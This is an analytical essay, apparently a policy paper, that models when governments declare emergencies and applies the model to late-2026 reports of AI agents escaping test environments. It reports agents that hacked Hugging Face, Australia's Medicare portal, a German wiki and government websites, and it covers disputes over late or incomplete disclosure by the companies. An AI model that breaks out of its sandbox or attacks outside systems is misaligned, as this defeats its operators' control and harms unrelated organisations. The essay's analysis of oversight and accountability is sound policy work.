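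Kwon's explanation can't be checked against OpenAI's internal records because none are public. The comparison with similar events looks bad for the company. OpenAI had briefed the European Commission on the Hugging Face attack before it became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The European Union's AI Act was about to give the Commission new powers over the company, while Australia had no law requiring it to report such incidents. Reuters also reported that OpenAI officials knew their agents had taken over a dormant German wiki but chose not to disclose it, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). OpenAI said that the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described.

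Two facts count in OpenAI's favour. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without the company's email, so a purely selfish company might have said nothing. OpenAI was also reviewing about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and by October it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Either overwork or a preference for silence could explain why the email was slow and badly addressed.

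The government's nine days look more like ordinary slowness, of which Services Australia has a long record. An audit found that between July 2019 and June 2025 the agency processed only 27% of its confirmed data breaches within the required time, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. Information Age quotes no message that suggests keeping the news from the Prime Minister. The messages of 18 September show officials trying to control the announcement for reasons unrelated to the danger, but by then the portal had been offline for three days, and the Prime Minister's office heard the news the next day.

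The "low" grade probably did more to slow the news. It was reasonable as a measure of lost data, and Albanese later called the privacy consequences minor. But it didn't reflect who had broken in, although this may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. NISA's level 5 rating at Fukushima was similarly incomplete because it left out the radioactive release. The "low" grade also treated the breach as one agency's problem. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and other agencies could have searched their logs sooner if somebody had warned them.

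Albanese had reasons to keep the breach quiet, since his government wants American AI companies to invest in Australia and was already in dispute with Washington over its rules for technology firms. He made the breach public anyway, after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Criticising a foreign company probably carried little political risk. In an August survey, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The government may also have feared that OpenAI or a reporter would announce the breach first.

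An urgent review followed, and the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. They include considering deadlines for companies to report AI security incidents, and a criminal offence that could apply to a developer who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful actions. Albanese also promised an AI safety regulator. Most of the recommendations described in the press deal with companies and would not by themselves get an email from an agency's public inbox to a minister any faster.

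### The pressures on Washington

The United States has more reason than any other government to avoid action that would harm an American AI company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* describes American dominance in AI as a hallmark of President Donald Trump's policy, and the Associated Press reported that he vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" the technology. If Washington halted an American model, Chinese developers could catch up, although China's Alibaba has had similar trouble with its own agents. Large sums are also at stake, since investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI companies in California alone this year.

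The government also uses AI. In September CNN reported that a US military AI system had produced a false report about nuclear weapons components on a Chinese ship, and that military aircraft took off before officials caught the mistake. *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, TRT Haber's article relaying the story, does not name the system's maker. If the account is right, the armed forces act on the output of such systems quickly enough for an error to matter. A department that relies on a model would have to help judge whether it is too dangerous to use, and the department's own work would suffer if it were found to be.

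The White House chose a voluntary agreement with the companies. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. The government loses little if a company breaks a voluntary accord, but such an accord gives officials no power to stop a model.

The White House took a harder line on disclosure. In October its new Super Intelligence Force, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, said that companies must report incidents immediately and repair the harm. It called this "not optional" and said it would not tolerate late reports, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The statement came after Anthropic told the government that one of its test models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department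 website. The tone may have been sharper because the United States was now an affected government as well as the host. The Force was also only days old, so this may simply have been its first chance to speak.

The Force did not say how it would check compliance with its demand or punish companies that failed to report, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which cites Axios. TRT Haber, however, took the demand as the start of compulsory accountability. At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the Force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process. Fischer and Presta, writing on 30 November, still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report a break-out, and they mention no finished process. State laws with reporting deadlines are in force or take effect in January, but no break-out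 so far has clearly met their definition of a reportable incident.

The federal guidance that did appear, on 16 October, is voluntary. Three agencies published ten practices for companies that train and test advanced agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies ask companies to plan for shutting agents down, preserve evidence for investigators, and share details of incidents and near misses with the government, and with the public where appropriate. Hoefer points out that the guidance covers an agent that escapes its operator's controls even if nobody outside the company is affected. That would include many events that companies currently have no duty to disclose.

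A government can want immediate reports and still be reluctant to declare an emergency. A private report does not damage officials publicly, and it lets them settle the matter with a phone call. If the Force gets the prompt reports it has asked for, officials will also be unable to say later that nobody told them.

### What Brussels and Singapore have asked for

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose AI models, test the models, order changes and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the Office, which judged the report insufficient. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

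Accounts differ on whether this is an investigation. Fischer and Presta write that the Office has opened one. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Such requests come before formal proceedings, and a company can be fined for a misleading answer, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, at least four months after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack.

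Some of the delay comes from the law. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Act would apply once a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers disagree. It is also unclear whether the attack was a "serious incident" that OpenAI had to report, since the definition covers death, damage to critical infrastructure and similar harms. The Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches but is not binding.

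A fine from the Commission could reach 3% of a company's annual sales and might anger Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. But the Commission has also been pushing for European independence in technology, and its officials were promoting the new rules two days before they took effect. Because the Commission has motives both to delay and to act, its slow pace is weak evidence of either.

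Singapore can cite fewer legal powers. On 13 October its coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI firms to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that the company contacts an affected organisation "when we're confident that we've identified something". The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that he gave no deadline and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one. His position is a retreat from what Kwon had told the Australians nine days earlier, because waiting until the company is confident means not passing on partial information.

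Singapore could also lose investment. OpenAI has promised it S$300 million, mostly for an AI laboratory, and Anthropic opened an office there the day after Shanmugam spoke. Singapore was among the first countries to ground the 737 MAX in 2019, but it may find it harder to restrict a company that is investing there.

### When declaring means switching off a model

Nobody has yet had to declare an emergency over an AI model that hospitals, firms and ministries use every day, so what follows is inference. Switching off such a model would interrupt their work whether or not the danger was real. Let D be the cost of that interruption. In the threshold formula it belongs beside r, the cost of retracting a reassurance, since the official pays both even when right to declare. Declaring then pays when

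p > (f + D − b + r) / (f + m)

In the earlier example, with f = 1 and m = 9, society's threshold was 0.1. If switching off the model does 3 units of harm, the threshold rises to 4/10, or 0.4. If it does 9 or more, declaring is never worthwhile, even when the danger is certain, because the shutdown does at least as much harm as the emergency would.

An official may fear for his job if he restricts an important product, but much of the disruption would fall on the public. A hospital that loses the software it uses to read scans will treat some patients late, and an official who hesitates for that reason may be doing what the public needs. But the disruption is easy to exaggerate. The company that sells the product has the best information about who uses it and a strong incentive to describe its customers as helpless without it.

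Dependence can also raise m, since a widely used model does more damage when it goes wrong. If D is 3 and m rises from 9 to 27, the threshold is 4/28, or about 0.14, which is close to where it started. Such a rise in m is likely if the danger lies in everyday use, as when a model begins to recommend wrong doses. If the danger lies elsewhere, such as in what the model could teach an attacker, dependence increases the harm from declaring but not the harm from waiting, so the threshold stays high.

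None of this justifies slow action over the Medicare breach. The agent was internal, so no hospital or ministry would have noticed if OpenAI had switched it off. The same is true of any model a company has not released. Pausing one delays the company's work and costs it money, but D for the public is close to zero, so a government that hesitated would need to give another reason.

Officials can act quickly when taking a product offline would cause little disruption, as Services Australia showed. On the day its staff confirmed a flaw in a portal that only published statistics, executives discussed what taking it offline would disrupt and had it down by 6 p.m. They would probably have taken longer to decide if the flaw had been in the system that pays doctors.

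Officials can also reduce D by restricting a model instead of switching it off, for example by cutting its internet access but still letting it summarise documents. This may be enough, but it can also let a government feel that it has acted while the danger remains. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA sent pilots a reminder but left every 737 MAX in service, and a second one crashed four months later.

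### Which government would declare first

A host government also bears the loss to its own AI industry. In the illustrative numbers below, that loss works like D, and f and m stay at 1 and 9 for every government. As before, the odds that the emergency is real double every three days.

| Government | Cost of interruption | Loss to its own industry | Threshold | Date of declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
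| Affected, uses the model little | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 | First |
| Affected, depends on the model | 3 | 0 | 0.4 | About 6 days later |
| Host, depends on the model | 3 | 3 | 0.7 | About 11 days later |

The order matches what happened to the 737 MAX, but it assumes that every government sees the same evidence on the same day. That was nearly true of a plane crash. With an AI model, the company sees the evidence first, and Australia learned of its own breach at least 29 days after OpenAI did. If the company told the United States at once and everyone else 12 days later, the United States would declare a day before any other government, despite its higher threshold. Foreign governments are therefore most likely to act first when the harm is visible to everyone, and the United States is most likely to act first when the evidence is still private.

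Governments also differ in what they can stop. A country can ban a foreign plane from its airspace and tell its hospitals to stop using a foreign model, but it cannot switch off an agent that runs on a company's computers in another country. Australia could take the portal offline, but only OpenAI, or an American authority with power over it, could have stopped the agent. An Australian declaration would have prevented little further harm, which is another reason to wait under the formula.

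The most likely first step is therefore for an affected government to suspend a model only in its own ministries or hospitals, without calling the situation an emergency. The EU has the clearest legal power to go further but has moved slowly. The United States might act sooner if a model damaged US systems, and could do so by pressing the company privately, without declaring an emergency.

Washington would find it harder to hold out if other countries acted first. In 2019 the FAA held out for three days before grounding the Boeing 737 MAX, and by the end its officials were defending the plane almost alone. If several large customers suspended an American model, the company would already have lost part of its business, so the host government would give up less by declaring an emergency. This reasoning would be weaker if Washington were the first to suspend a widely used American model on evidence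 that its allies had also seen.

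## What politicians, agencies and companies gain by declaring too much

A president who would lose by declaring an emergency over an American AI model may gain by declaring one over a flood. The simplest gain is money. After a president declares a major disaster, the federal government usually pays at least 75% of the cost of repairing roads and public buildings, so a governor can gain by asking for help with a storm that the state could have handled alone. A declaration can also bring an official new powers or a week of television coverage. In the threshold formula, the reward, b, includes all of these gains.

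An official who declares to protect himself from later blame has a high m instead. If a false alarm would do him 1 unit of harm and missing an emergency would end his career, a harm of 49 units, his threshold is 1/50, or 0.02. That is a fifth of society's threshold in the earlier example. When he declares at exactly that probability, about 49 in 50 of his declarations will be false alarms. Outsiders would struggle to prove his motive, because he has no plans for the money or the powers and his notes would show only worry.

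### Disaster declarations and elections

American disaster declarations offer the best data on these rewards, because presidents make dozens a year and elections are held on fixed dates. A governor normally requests the declaration, and the president can agree or refuse without giving reasons. The Stafford Act, the federal disaster law, sets only the vague standard that the disaster must be more than state and local governments can handle.

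Garrett and Sobel (2003), in *The Political Economy of FEMA Disaster Payments*, studied declarations in the 50 states from 1991 to 1999. They measured a state's importance to the president as

V × [1 − 4(X − 0.5)²]

where V is the state's number of electoral votes and X is the share of presidential elections from 1956 to 1996 that the Democrats won there. A state with 10 electoral votes scores 10 if the parties won equally often, but only about 3.3 if the Democrats won one election in eleven. The regressions controlled for income, region, year and the number of disasters that insurers recorded. More important states received more declarations, and the rate was highest in 1996, when Bill Clinton was running for re-election. Presidents did not seem to favour governors of their own party.

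This measure mixes political importance with need, because a state with many electoral votes also has many people and buildings in the path of a storm and may need more help. The study's best-known result, that politics explains nearly half of all disaster relief, concerns spending after a declaration, not the decision to declare. Garrett and Sobel calculated that figure, 44.5%, from the extra money that states received if their members of the House sat on subcommittees overseeing the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

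Reeves, in *Political Disaster* (2011), measured a state's competitiveness independently of its size, using the losing party's average share of the vote in the previous three presidential elections. He analysed 1,200 state-years from 1981 to 2004 and controlled for the number and cost of the disasters that insurers recorded. From 1989 onward, a highly competitive state could expect 0.87 declarations a year and an uncompetitive one 0.43. He found no such relationship before 1989. Congress had widened the president's discretion in late 1988, which may explain the change, but Ronald Reagan left office at almost the same time, and Reeves could not rule out that later presidents behaved differently.

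The doubling is the difference between states at opposite ends of the range of competitiveness. For a more typical difference of one standard deviation, his coefficient implies about 18% more declarations. It also implies about 45% more declarations in the fourth year of a president's term than in the first.

Voters seem to reward presidents for declarations, while taxpayers across the country pay for the relief. Across 300 statewide results from 1984 to 2004, each declaration in the months before a presidential election was associated with about 1.3 percentage points more of the vote for the president's party. This agrees with Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters reward relief spending.

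"The best predictor of a presidential disaster declaration, bar none, is actual need," Reeves told Harvard Magazine in *The Politics of Disaster*. He said politics had its influence in marginal cases, such as a 1994 freeze in Michigan that brought less than $6 million in aid. His data also include 91 state-years in which the president declared a disaster although insurers recorded no catastrophe. These cases are weak evidence of inflation, because a third of them come from Alaska, Montana, North Dakota and Vermont, which have few electoral votes. Insurers also counted only events with at least $25 million in insured losses, and a bad flood in a thinly populated state can easily fall short of that.

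Comparing states also cannot show how many declarations there should have been. Reeves's regressions would look the same whether presidents declared too many disasters in competitive states or refused deserving requests from safe ones.

Researchers disagree about whether presidents favour electorally valuable states when they provide disaster relief. Williamson (2017) concluded in a doctoral dissertation that presidents do not consider a state's electoral value. Kriner and Reeves (2015), in *Presidential Particularism in Disaster Declarations and Military Base Closures*, found strong evidence that Barack Obama favoured swing states and his party's core states in 2012. Governors may also contribute to the pattern. Gasper and Reeves (2010), in *Governors as Opportunists*, argue that governors exploit their states' electoral importance when they request declarations, so swing states could receive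 more declarations even if the president approved requests impartially.

### Terror alerts before an election

A terror warning costs a government less than disaster relief and is harder for outsiders to check. In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, George W. Bush's administration introduced a five-colour terrorist threat scale, from green (low) to red (severe). The national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour, and officials raised it to orange five times between September 2002 and December 2003. They could not publish most of the intelligence behind each change, so the public could not tell whether an alert was well founded or just politically convenient.

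Robb Willer, then a graduate student in sociology at Cornell University, compared terror warnings reported in The Washington Post between February 2001 and May 2004 with Gallup's approval ratings for President Bush, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval* (2004). On average, Bush's approval rose by 2.75 percentage points in the week after a warning. The blog Southerly Buster (2004) quoted a news report in which Willer said he had controlled for the Afghan war, the start of the Iraq war and the capture of Saddam Hussein, but not for good economic news or other positive developments.

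An average over three years can hide changes within that period. Brian Silver, a political scientist at Michigan State University, told The State News (2004) that higher alerts had helped Bush shortly after September 11 but later had the opposite effect. His surveys, most of them in Michigan, found that alerts made people more worried about an attack. If Silver was right, an alert in the autumn of 2004 would have frightened voters without winning them over to Bush. But officials would have decided whether to issue one based on the effect they expected, and many people in Washington believed that fear helped the president.

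On 1 August 2004, three days after the Democratic convention ended, the government raised the terror threat level to orange for financial buildings in New York, New Jersey and Washington. Officials soon acknowledged that much of the intelligence was three or four years old. Democrats suspected a political motive, and Tom Ridge, the secretary of homeland security, replied that his department did not "do politics". Sharon Castillo, a spokeswoman for Bush's campaign, told The State News that the threat level had nothing to do with politics.

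In his memoir, *The Test of Our Times* (2009), Ridge wrote that the attorney general, John Ashcroft, and the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had pressed for a higher alert just before the 2004 election, after Osama bin Laden released a videotape. Ridge opposed it and wondered, "Is this about security or politics?" Bush's homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend, denied that politics had played any part, as did spokesmen for Ashcroft and Rumsfeld. While promoting the book, Ridge said he was not second-guessing his colleagues.

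Ridge was selling a book, and the other officials had reputations to protect. His account is somewhat more credible because he told reporters in 2005, long before the memoir, that other officials had often wanted to raise the level on evidence he thought too thin. But he offered no record to support his suspicion about his colleagues' motives. A new message from bin Laden days before an election was also a plausible reason for alarm, since bombers had killed about 190 people in Madrid three days before Spain's election that March. Even if the pressure was political, it failed, because the government did not raise the level.

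### When governments reach for emergency powers

At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2016, and about nine in ten national constitutions provide for one. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have studied when governments use these provisions and what happens afterward.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, examined 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. Governments were more likely to declare an emergency after more terrorist incidents, but less likely to do so in election years, apparently because they expected voters to dislike it. American presidents, by contrast, are more likely to declare disasters in election years. The difference is probably that a disaster declaration sends voters money, while a state of emergency can mean curfews and searches. Declaring an emergency over terrorism shortly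 before an election may therefore hurt a government politically.

Government repression generally increased substantially once an emergency began. Governments may have wanted the powers for their own ends, or they may have been fighting a serious insurgency. Countries already under an emergency also suffered more attacks, either because the powers did not work or because governments had foreseen the violence.

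Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, studied natural disasters, which a government cannot stage. They found that more people die in a disaster of the same severity where the constitution gives the executive more advantages in an emergency. They had not expected this, and they thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. That is reasonable, but they chose the explanation after seeing the result. Countries that give their rulers sweeping emergency powers may also have weaker hospitals or worse roads, which would increase deaths in an earthquake whatever the rulers wanted.

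Unlawful declarations are better evidence of a government serving itself than lawful ones. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali identified 115 unlawful declarations among 853, or about one in seven, in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*. These were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and more common under autocratic governments. A frightened government can also break the law in good faith, but it is harder to explain why it would do so more often over protests than over floods.

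An American president can stretch the idea of an emergency a long way without inventing any facts. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat". In April 2025 Donald Trump declared one over the country's trade deficit and imposed tariffs on imports from almost every country. The United States had run a trade deficit in goods every year since the mid-1970s, so the threat was hardly unusual, and the powers matched a trade policy he had wanted for decades. This suggests that he inflated the emergency to pursue that policy.

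On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the Act does not authorise tariffs. It did not decide whether the trade deficit was an emergency. Future presidents can therefore declare this kind of emergency as easily as before, but they gain less from doing so.

### Senator Sanders's "national emergency"

On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". Because he is not the president, this was a warning rather than a formal declaration. He wanted to pass a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities) and pause work on other advanced systems until safety rules exist. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Gioino reported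 that no vote followed the speech and that the bill had not moved since it reached a Senate committee in September.

Sanders argued that AI threatens jobs, privacy, democracy and children's well-being, and that humans might lose control of it. According to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, he supported the last claim by citing Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, as putting the chance of human extinction within a few decades at 10–20%. He also cited the breach of Australia's Medicare portal and recent disruptions to air travel, banking, email and a classified communications system at the National Security Agency.

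These outages were the weakest part of Sanders's case for declaring an emergency over AI. He said they might be the beginning of "catastrophic breakdowns", but he did not show that AI had caused them. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reported that Trump said the outages did not worry him and that his administration said they were not major coordinated cyberattacks. The administration had its own reason to sound calm, since members of Congress were asking why Trump had not restored an expert board that used to review such failures.

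Sanders conceded that his fears might be misplaced and said he would "rather be safe than sorry". His argument rests on how bad each mistake would be. If m is the end of humanity, the threshold f/(f + m) is close to zero, and almost any probability would justify declaring an emergency. The same reasoning would support an emergency over every danger that somebody calls fatal to humanity, so the argument also depends on the probability being more than a guess and on a pause reducing it. An American pause would do less good if Chinese developers carried on, and Sanders has called for cooperation with China on AI safety.

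He also presented the emergency as something voters already felt. The polls and election results support him on some points more than others.

| Evidence | Result | What people were judging |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup poll | 70% oppose AI data centres in their area | A building near their home |
| Poll cited by Sanders | 81% say Congress does too little to regulate AI | Ordinary regulation |
| Politico poll | About two in three see at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | The danger itself |
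| Ballot measures, November 2026 | Voters passed 46 of 47 restrictions on data centres | Local building projects |

People object to data centres because of noise, water use and electricity bills, among other reasons, so the midterm votes are weak evidence of concern about extinction. The Politico poll is closer to his subject, but public fear is evidence of the reward for declaring an emergency, not of how large the danger is.

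Sanders's critics can point to that reward. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) described his speech as a political playbook for the 2028 presidential race. Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, and Gioino noted that Sanders could hold hearings as a committee chairman from January. The Cato Institute denied that there was an emergency. Amazon, Meta and other companies that publish open models for anyone to download and run would also have a commercial reason to oppose his pause.

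But Sanders held these views before they were popular. The Congressional Record (2026) shows him warning the Senate about AI on 25 February, more than eight months before the midterms, and Curi notes that he championed a halt to data centres well before it became a potent electoral issue. A politician who only followed the polls would have started later. There is also no public evidence that he privately thinks the danger is slight, which is the first thing to look for in an inflated declaration. He may still have been opportunistic in choosing the words "national emergency" in the month after the election, even if he sincerely believed them.

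Supporters can inflate a story too. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported in *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) that Anthropic was "halting development" of its most advanced models. Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, reported the narrower fact that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks.

### Do AI companies exaggerate the danger?

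Sanders took much of his evidence from people who build AI, and some critics think those people exaggerate its dangers. The critics argue that a frightening model is a good advertisement, because customers will assume that software able to break into a bank can also do an analyst's job. They also accuse AI companies of wanting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

The first accusation goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote passable news stories, for fear that people would misuse it. The announcement won OpenAI a lot of attention. Nine months later the company released the model and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That was a false alarm in the sense used here, but it did little harm, and there is no record that OpenAI thought the risk was slight when it raised it.

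The computer scientist Andrew Ng said in 2023 that large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction from AI to bring about regulation that would burden open-source competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to capture its regulators. Both men had investments in AI companies that stricter rules might hurt, so they too had a financial interest in the debate, though this does not make them wrong.

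The proposals of late 2026 show why the accusation is hard to settle. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself, and Phillips reported that this drew immediate criticism from the industry. The same day OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared safety standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind careless ones. A company that feared a disaster would want such rules, since it could slow down without losing customers, but so would a leading company that feared only its competitors, because a speed limit makes it harder for anyone to overtake.

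The details of the rules could help distinguish these explanations. A requirement that costs every developer the same fixed sum favours large companies, whereas a limit that applies only to the most capable models mainly restricts the companies proposing it. Most of what the two companies published that week was of the second kind, which is some evidence against the idea that they wanted to crush small rivals, but weaker evidence about their intentions toward rivals of their own size.

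### Was the July incident overstated or understated?

Critics have accused OpenAI of both underplaying and overstating the attack on Hugging Face. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) appeared two days after the company admitted its part in the attack. The FBI declined to comment, and others called for more transparency.

Anyone who thought OpenAI had overstated the incident could point to the word "unprecedented", which made its agents sound uniquely capable. The word turned out to be doubtful because Google's model had hacked three companies in May and OpenAI's own agent had entered the Australian portal in June. Nobody had announced either breach by 23 July, and OpenAI may not have known about them. The attack may still have been unprecedented in scale.

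Later evidence, including the 80 or so cases that OpenAI reported to California, mostly supports the opposite complaint. If the July announcement was meant as publicity, it led to a lawsuit, official inquiries in several countries and a bill to ban the company's main goal, some of which OpenAI might have foreseen. OpenAI also did not choose the timing, because Hugging Face had spoken first.

The contractor Irregular has given a more ordinary account of the breaches that followed. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a London conference that human error and time pressure were to blame, Bloomberg reported. He said staff had not set up the barriers isolating the tests as intended, and the models had not subverted any safeguards. According to Bloomberg, the error let models reach the internet, where some hacked into outside systems. Bloomberg listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google among the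 companies that had disclosed incidents in tests overseen by Irregular, but did not say whether the Hugging Face attack was one of them.

If Lahav is right, these breaches are poor evidence that AI can break out of a properly built test, and anyone who described them as escapes made them sound more alarming than they were. Some security experts agreed that correct settings might have prevented some of the breaches. Even if he is right, the breaches were harmful, because once the models were online they attacked companies that had nothing to do with the tests.

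Lahav's account needs checking as well. His admission of a mistake is more believable because he accepted blame, but he also called the fix "very straightforward" and said staff had solved the problem the same day. Anthropic's breaches came from tests that went back to April, and Google's happened in May. If the error affected tests over several weeks, "the same day" can only mean the day somebody noticed it. Lahav has disclosed few technical details, and an 11,000-word post he published in August did not explain what went wrong. Irregular's business depends on AI companies trusting it with their models, so an account of one simple, finished error suits it better than one of repeated errors.

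### What a company's sacrifice can prove

Defenders of the companies reply that companies that only wanted publicity would not give up revenue for it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made decisions that gave rivals time to catch up. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model and says it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve its successors. OpenAI shelved its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

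A sacrifice, such as pausing work, is evidence that a company believes its own warnings only if an insincere company would be less likely to make it. Suppose an observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If a sincere company would pause in 60% of such situations and an insincere one in 30%, a pause raises the probability of sincerity from one half to two thirds. If the insincere company would also pause in 60% of them, because it values the praise more than the lost time, the observer learns nothing about sincerity from the pause. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has good figures because outsiders do not know how much a company loses by pausing. A company may need the time anyway, to finish a data centre or repair a training method, and can then present the gap in its schedule as caution.

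Pausing could also protect the company from lawsuits and investigations, which it fears more than a disaster. OpenAI faced California's suit and other investigations, and releasing a model that had worried its own researchers could have brought more. That would be a selfish reason for caution, and it would require the danger to be at least partly real.

Staff remarks may be better evidence when nobody is allowed to attribute them, because they then bring the company little publicity. The Cato Institute described a gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area in October 2026 at which employees of leading AI companies warned about their own employers' models, under a rule that forbids reporting who said what. One speculated that swarms of agents could take hospital systems offline. Most of those present seemed to agree that the companies had not shown they could stop agents from escaping tests.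 But the speakers had chosen to attend a conference about such dangers, so they probably worried more than their colleagues did.

The accusation of marketing therefore rests almost entirely on what the companies could gain. BP's records showed that someone had altered figures on the flow of oil, but in this case no leaked memo shows executives agreeing to exaggerate a risk they thought small. The defence has little more evidence, only a few sacrifices of unknown size and statements by current and former employees. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer whom Sanders quoted, give similar warnings and have no AI product to sell. Their arguments would need an answer even if every company were exaggerating for profit.

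### The fear of emergency powers before an emergency

The Cato Institute's October paper warns that growing concern about catastrophic AI may make the use of emergency powers seem normal before any emergency has happened. A poll it cites found that 17% of Americans think advanced AI is almost certain to destroy humanity, and another 46% think this significantly or moderately likely. Frightened voters might welcome a governor who suspended laws or seized a data centre, which would make the governor's reward, b, large.

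The poll shows that an audience exists, but the paper gives only weak evidence that officials mean to exploit it. It quotes Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, saying that leaders should listen when experts urge them to slow down and ask for guardrails. Pritzker was arguing for regulation and did not mention emergency powers. Cato is a libertarian organisation that opposes many uses of executive power, so its warning was predictable, but the broad state laws it describes do exist.

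Presidents have declared national emergencies to pursue AI policy goals other than stopping a dangerous model. In August 2023 Joe Biden declared one over the progress of rival countries, chiefly China, in semiconductors, quantum computing and AI, which allowed him to restrict American investment there. Donald Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later he told the World Economic Forum that he would use emergency declarations to get power plants for AI built quickly.

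## Ways to change the incentives

Reformers can change every term in the threshold formula. They can reduce the penalty for a false alarm (f) or for retracting a reassurance (r), increase the penalty for a missed emergency (m), shrink the reward for declaring (b), or give the decision to someone whose losses are closer to the public's. Most proposals address only one failure, though, and a remedy for late declarations can easily encourage inflated ones.

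### Compensation for countries that report

The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, a group of outside experts that Margaret Chan appointed in March 2015, called WHO's delay over Ebola "unjustifiable". It also blamed other governments, which punish countries for being open about outbreaks by imposing travel and trade barriers. Its proposed remedies included insurance to offset a country's economic losses, with payment triggered by WHO's risk assessments.

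Insurance can offset the trade losses that follow from reporting an outbreak. In the simplified model of outbreak reporting, a government stayed silent because reporting would bring benefits worth 6 but cost 10 in trade. A payment of more than 4 would change its decision, provided it had to report the outbreak itself to qualify. If the insurance also paid after a journalist exposed the outbreak, the government could stay silent and still hope to collect.

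The conditions that trigger a payment matter as much as its size. In 2017 the World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which included insurance that covered the cost of fighting outbreaks but not lost trade. The insurance paid nothing for the Ebola epidemic that began in eastern Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,200 people, because too few died outside Congo to meet the terms. Strict terms like these make false claims difficult, but they can't reward anyone for reporting the first cases, because the money arrives only after a disease has killed people in two countries. Paying on the first report could instead let a poor country gain by calling a few unexplained fevers an outbreak.

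Insurance for countries would not have helped WHO officials much, because a payment to Guinea would not have protected Chan from a second accusation of exaggerating. The panel listed among the causes of the 2014 delay the officials' reluctance to challenge governments and the criticism WHO had received for declaring an emergency over H1N1. Because the panel had met senior WHO staff, its finding is better evidence than anything in the leaked memos that the influenza backlash slowed WHO, although the panel did not say how much the backlash mattered.

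The panel also wanted reviewers to consider sanctions against states that impose unjustified barriers, and cited the World Trade Organization's procedures as a precedent. If a country's barriers stopped health workers from reaching patients, the matter could go to the UN Security Council. Effective sanctions would lower f for every country that might have an outbreak, without anyone needing to pay for insurance.

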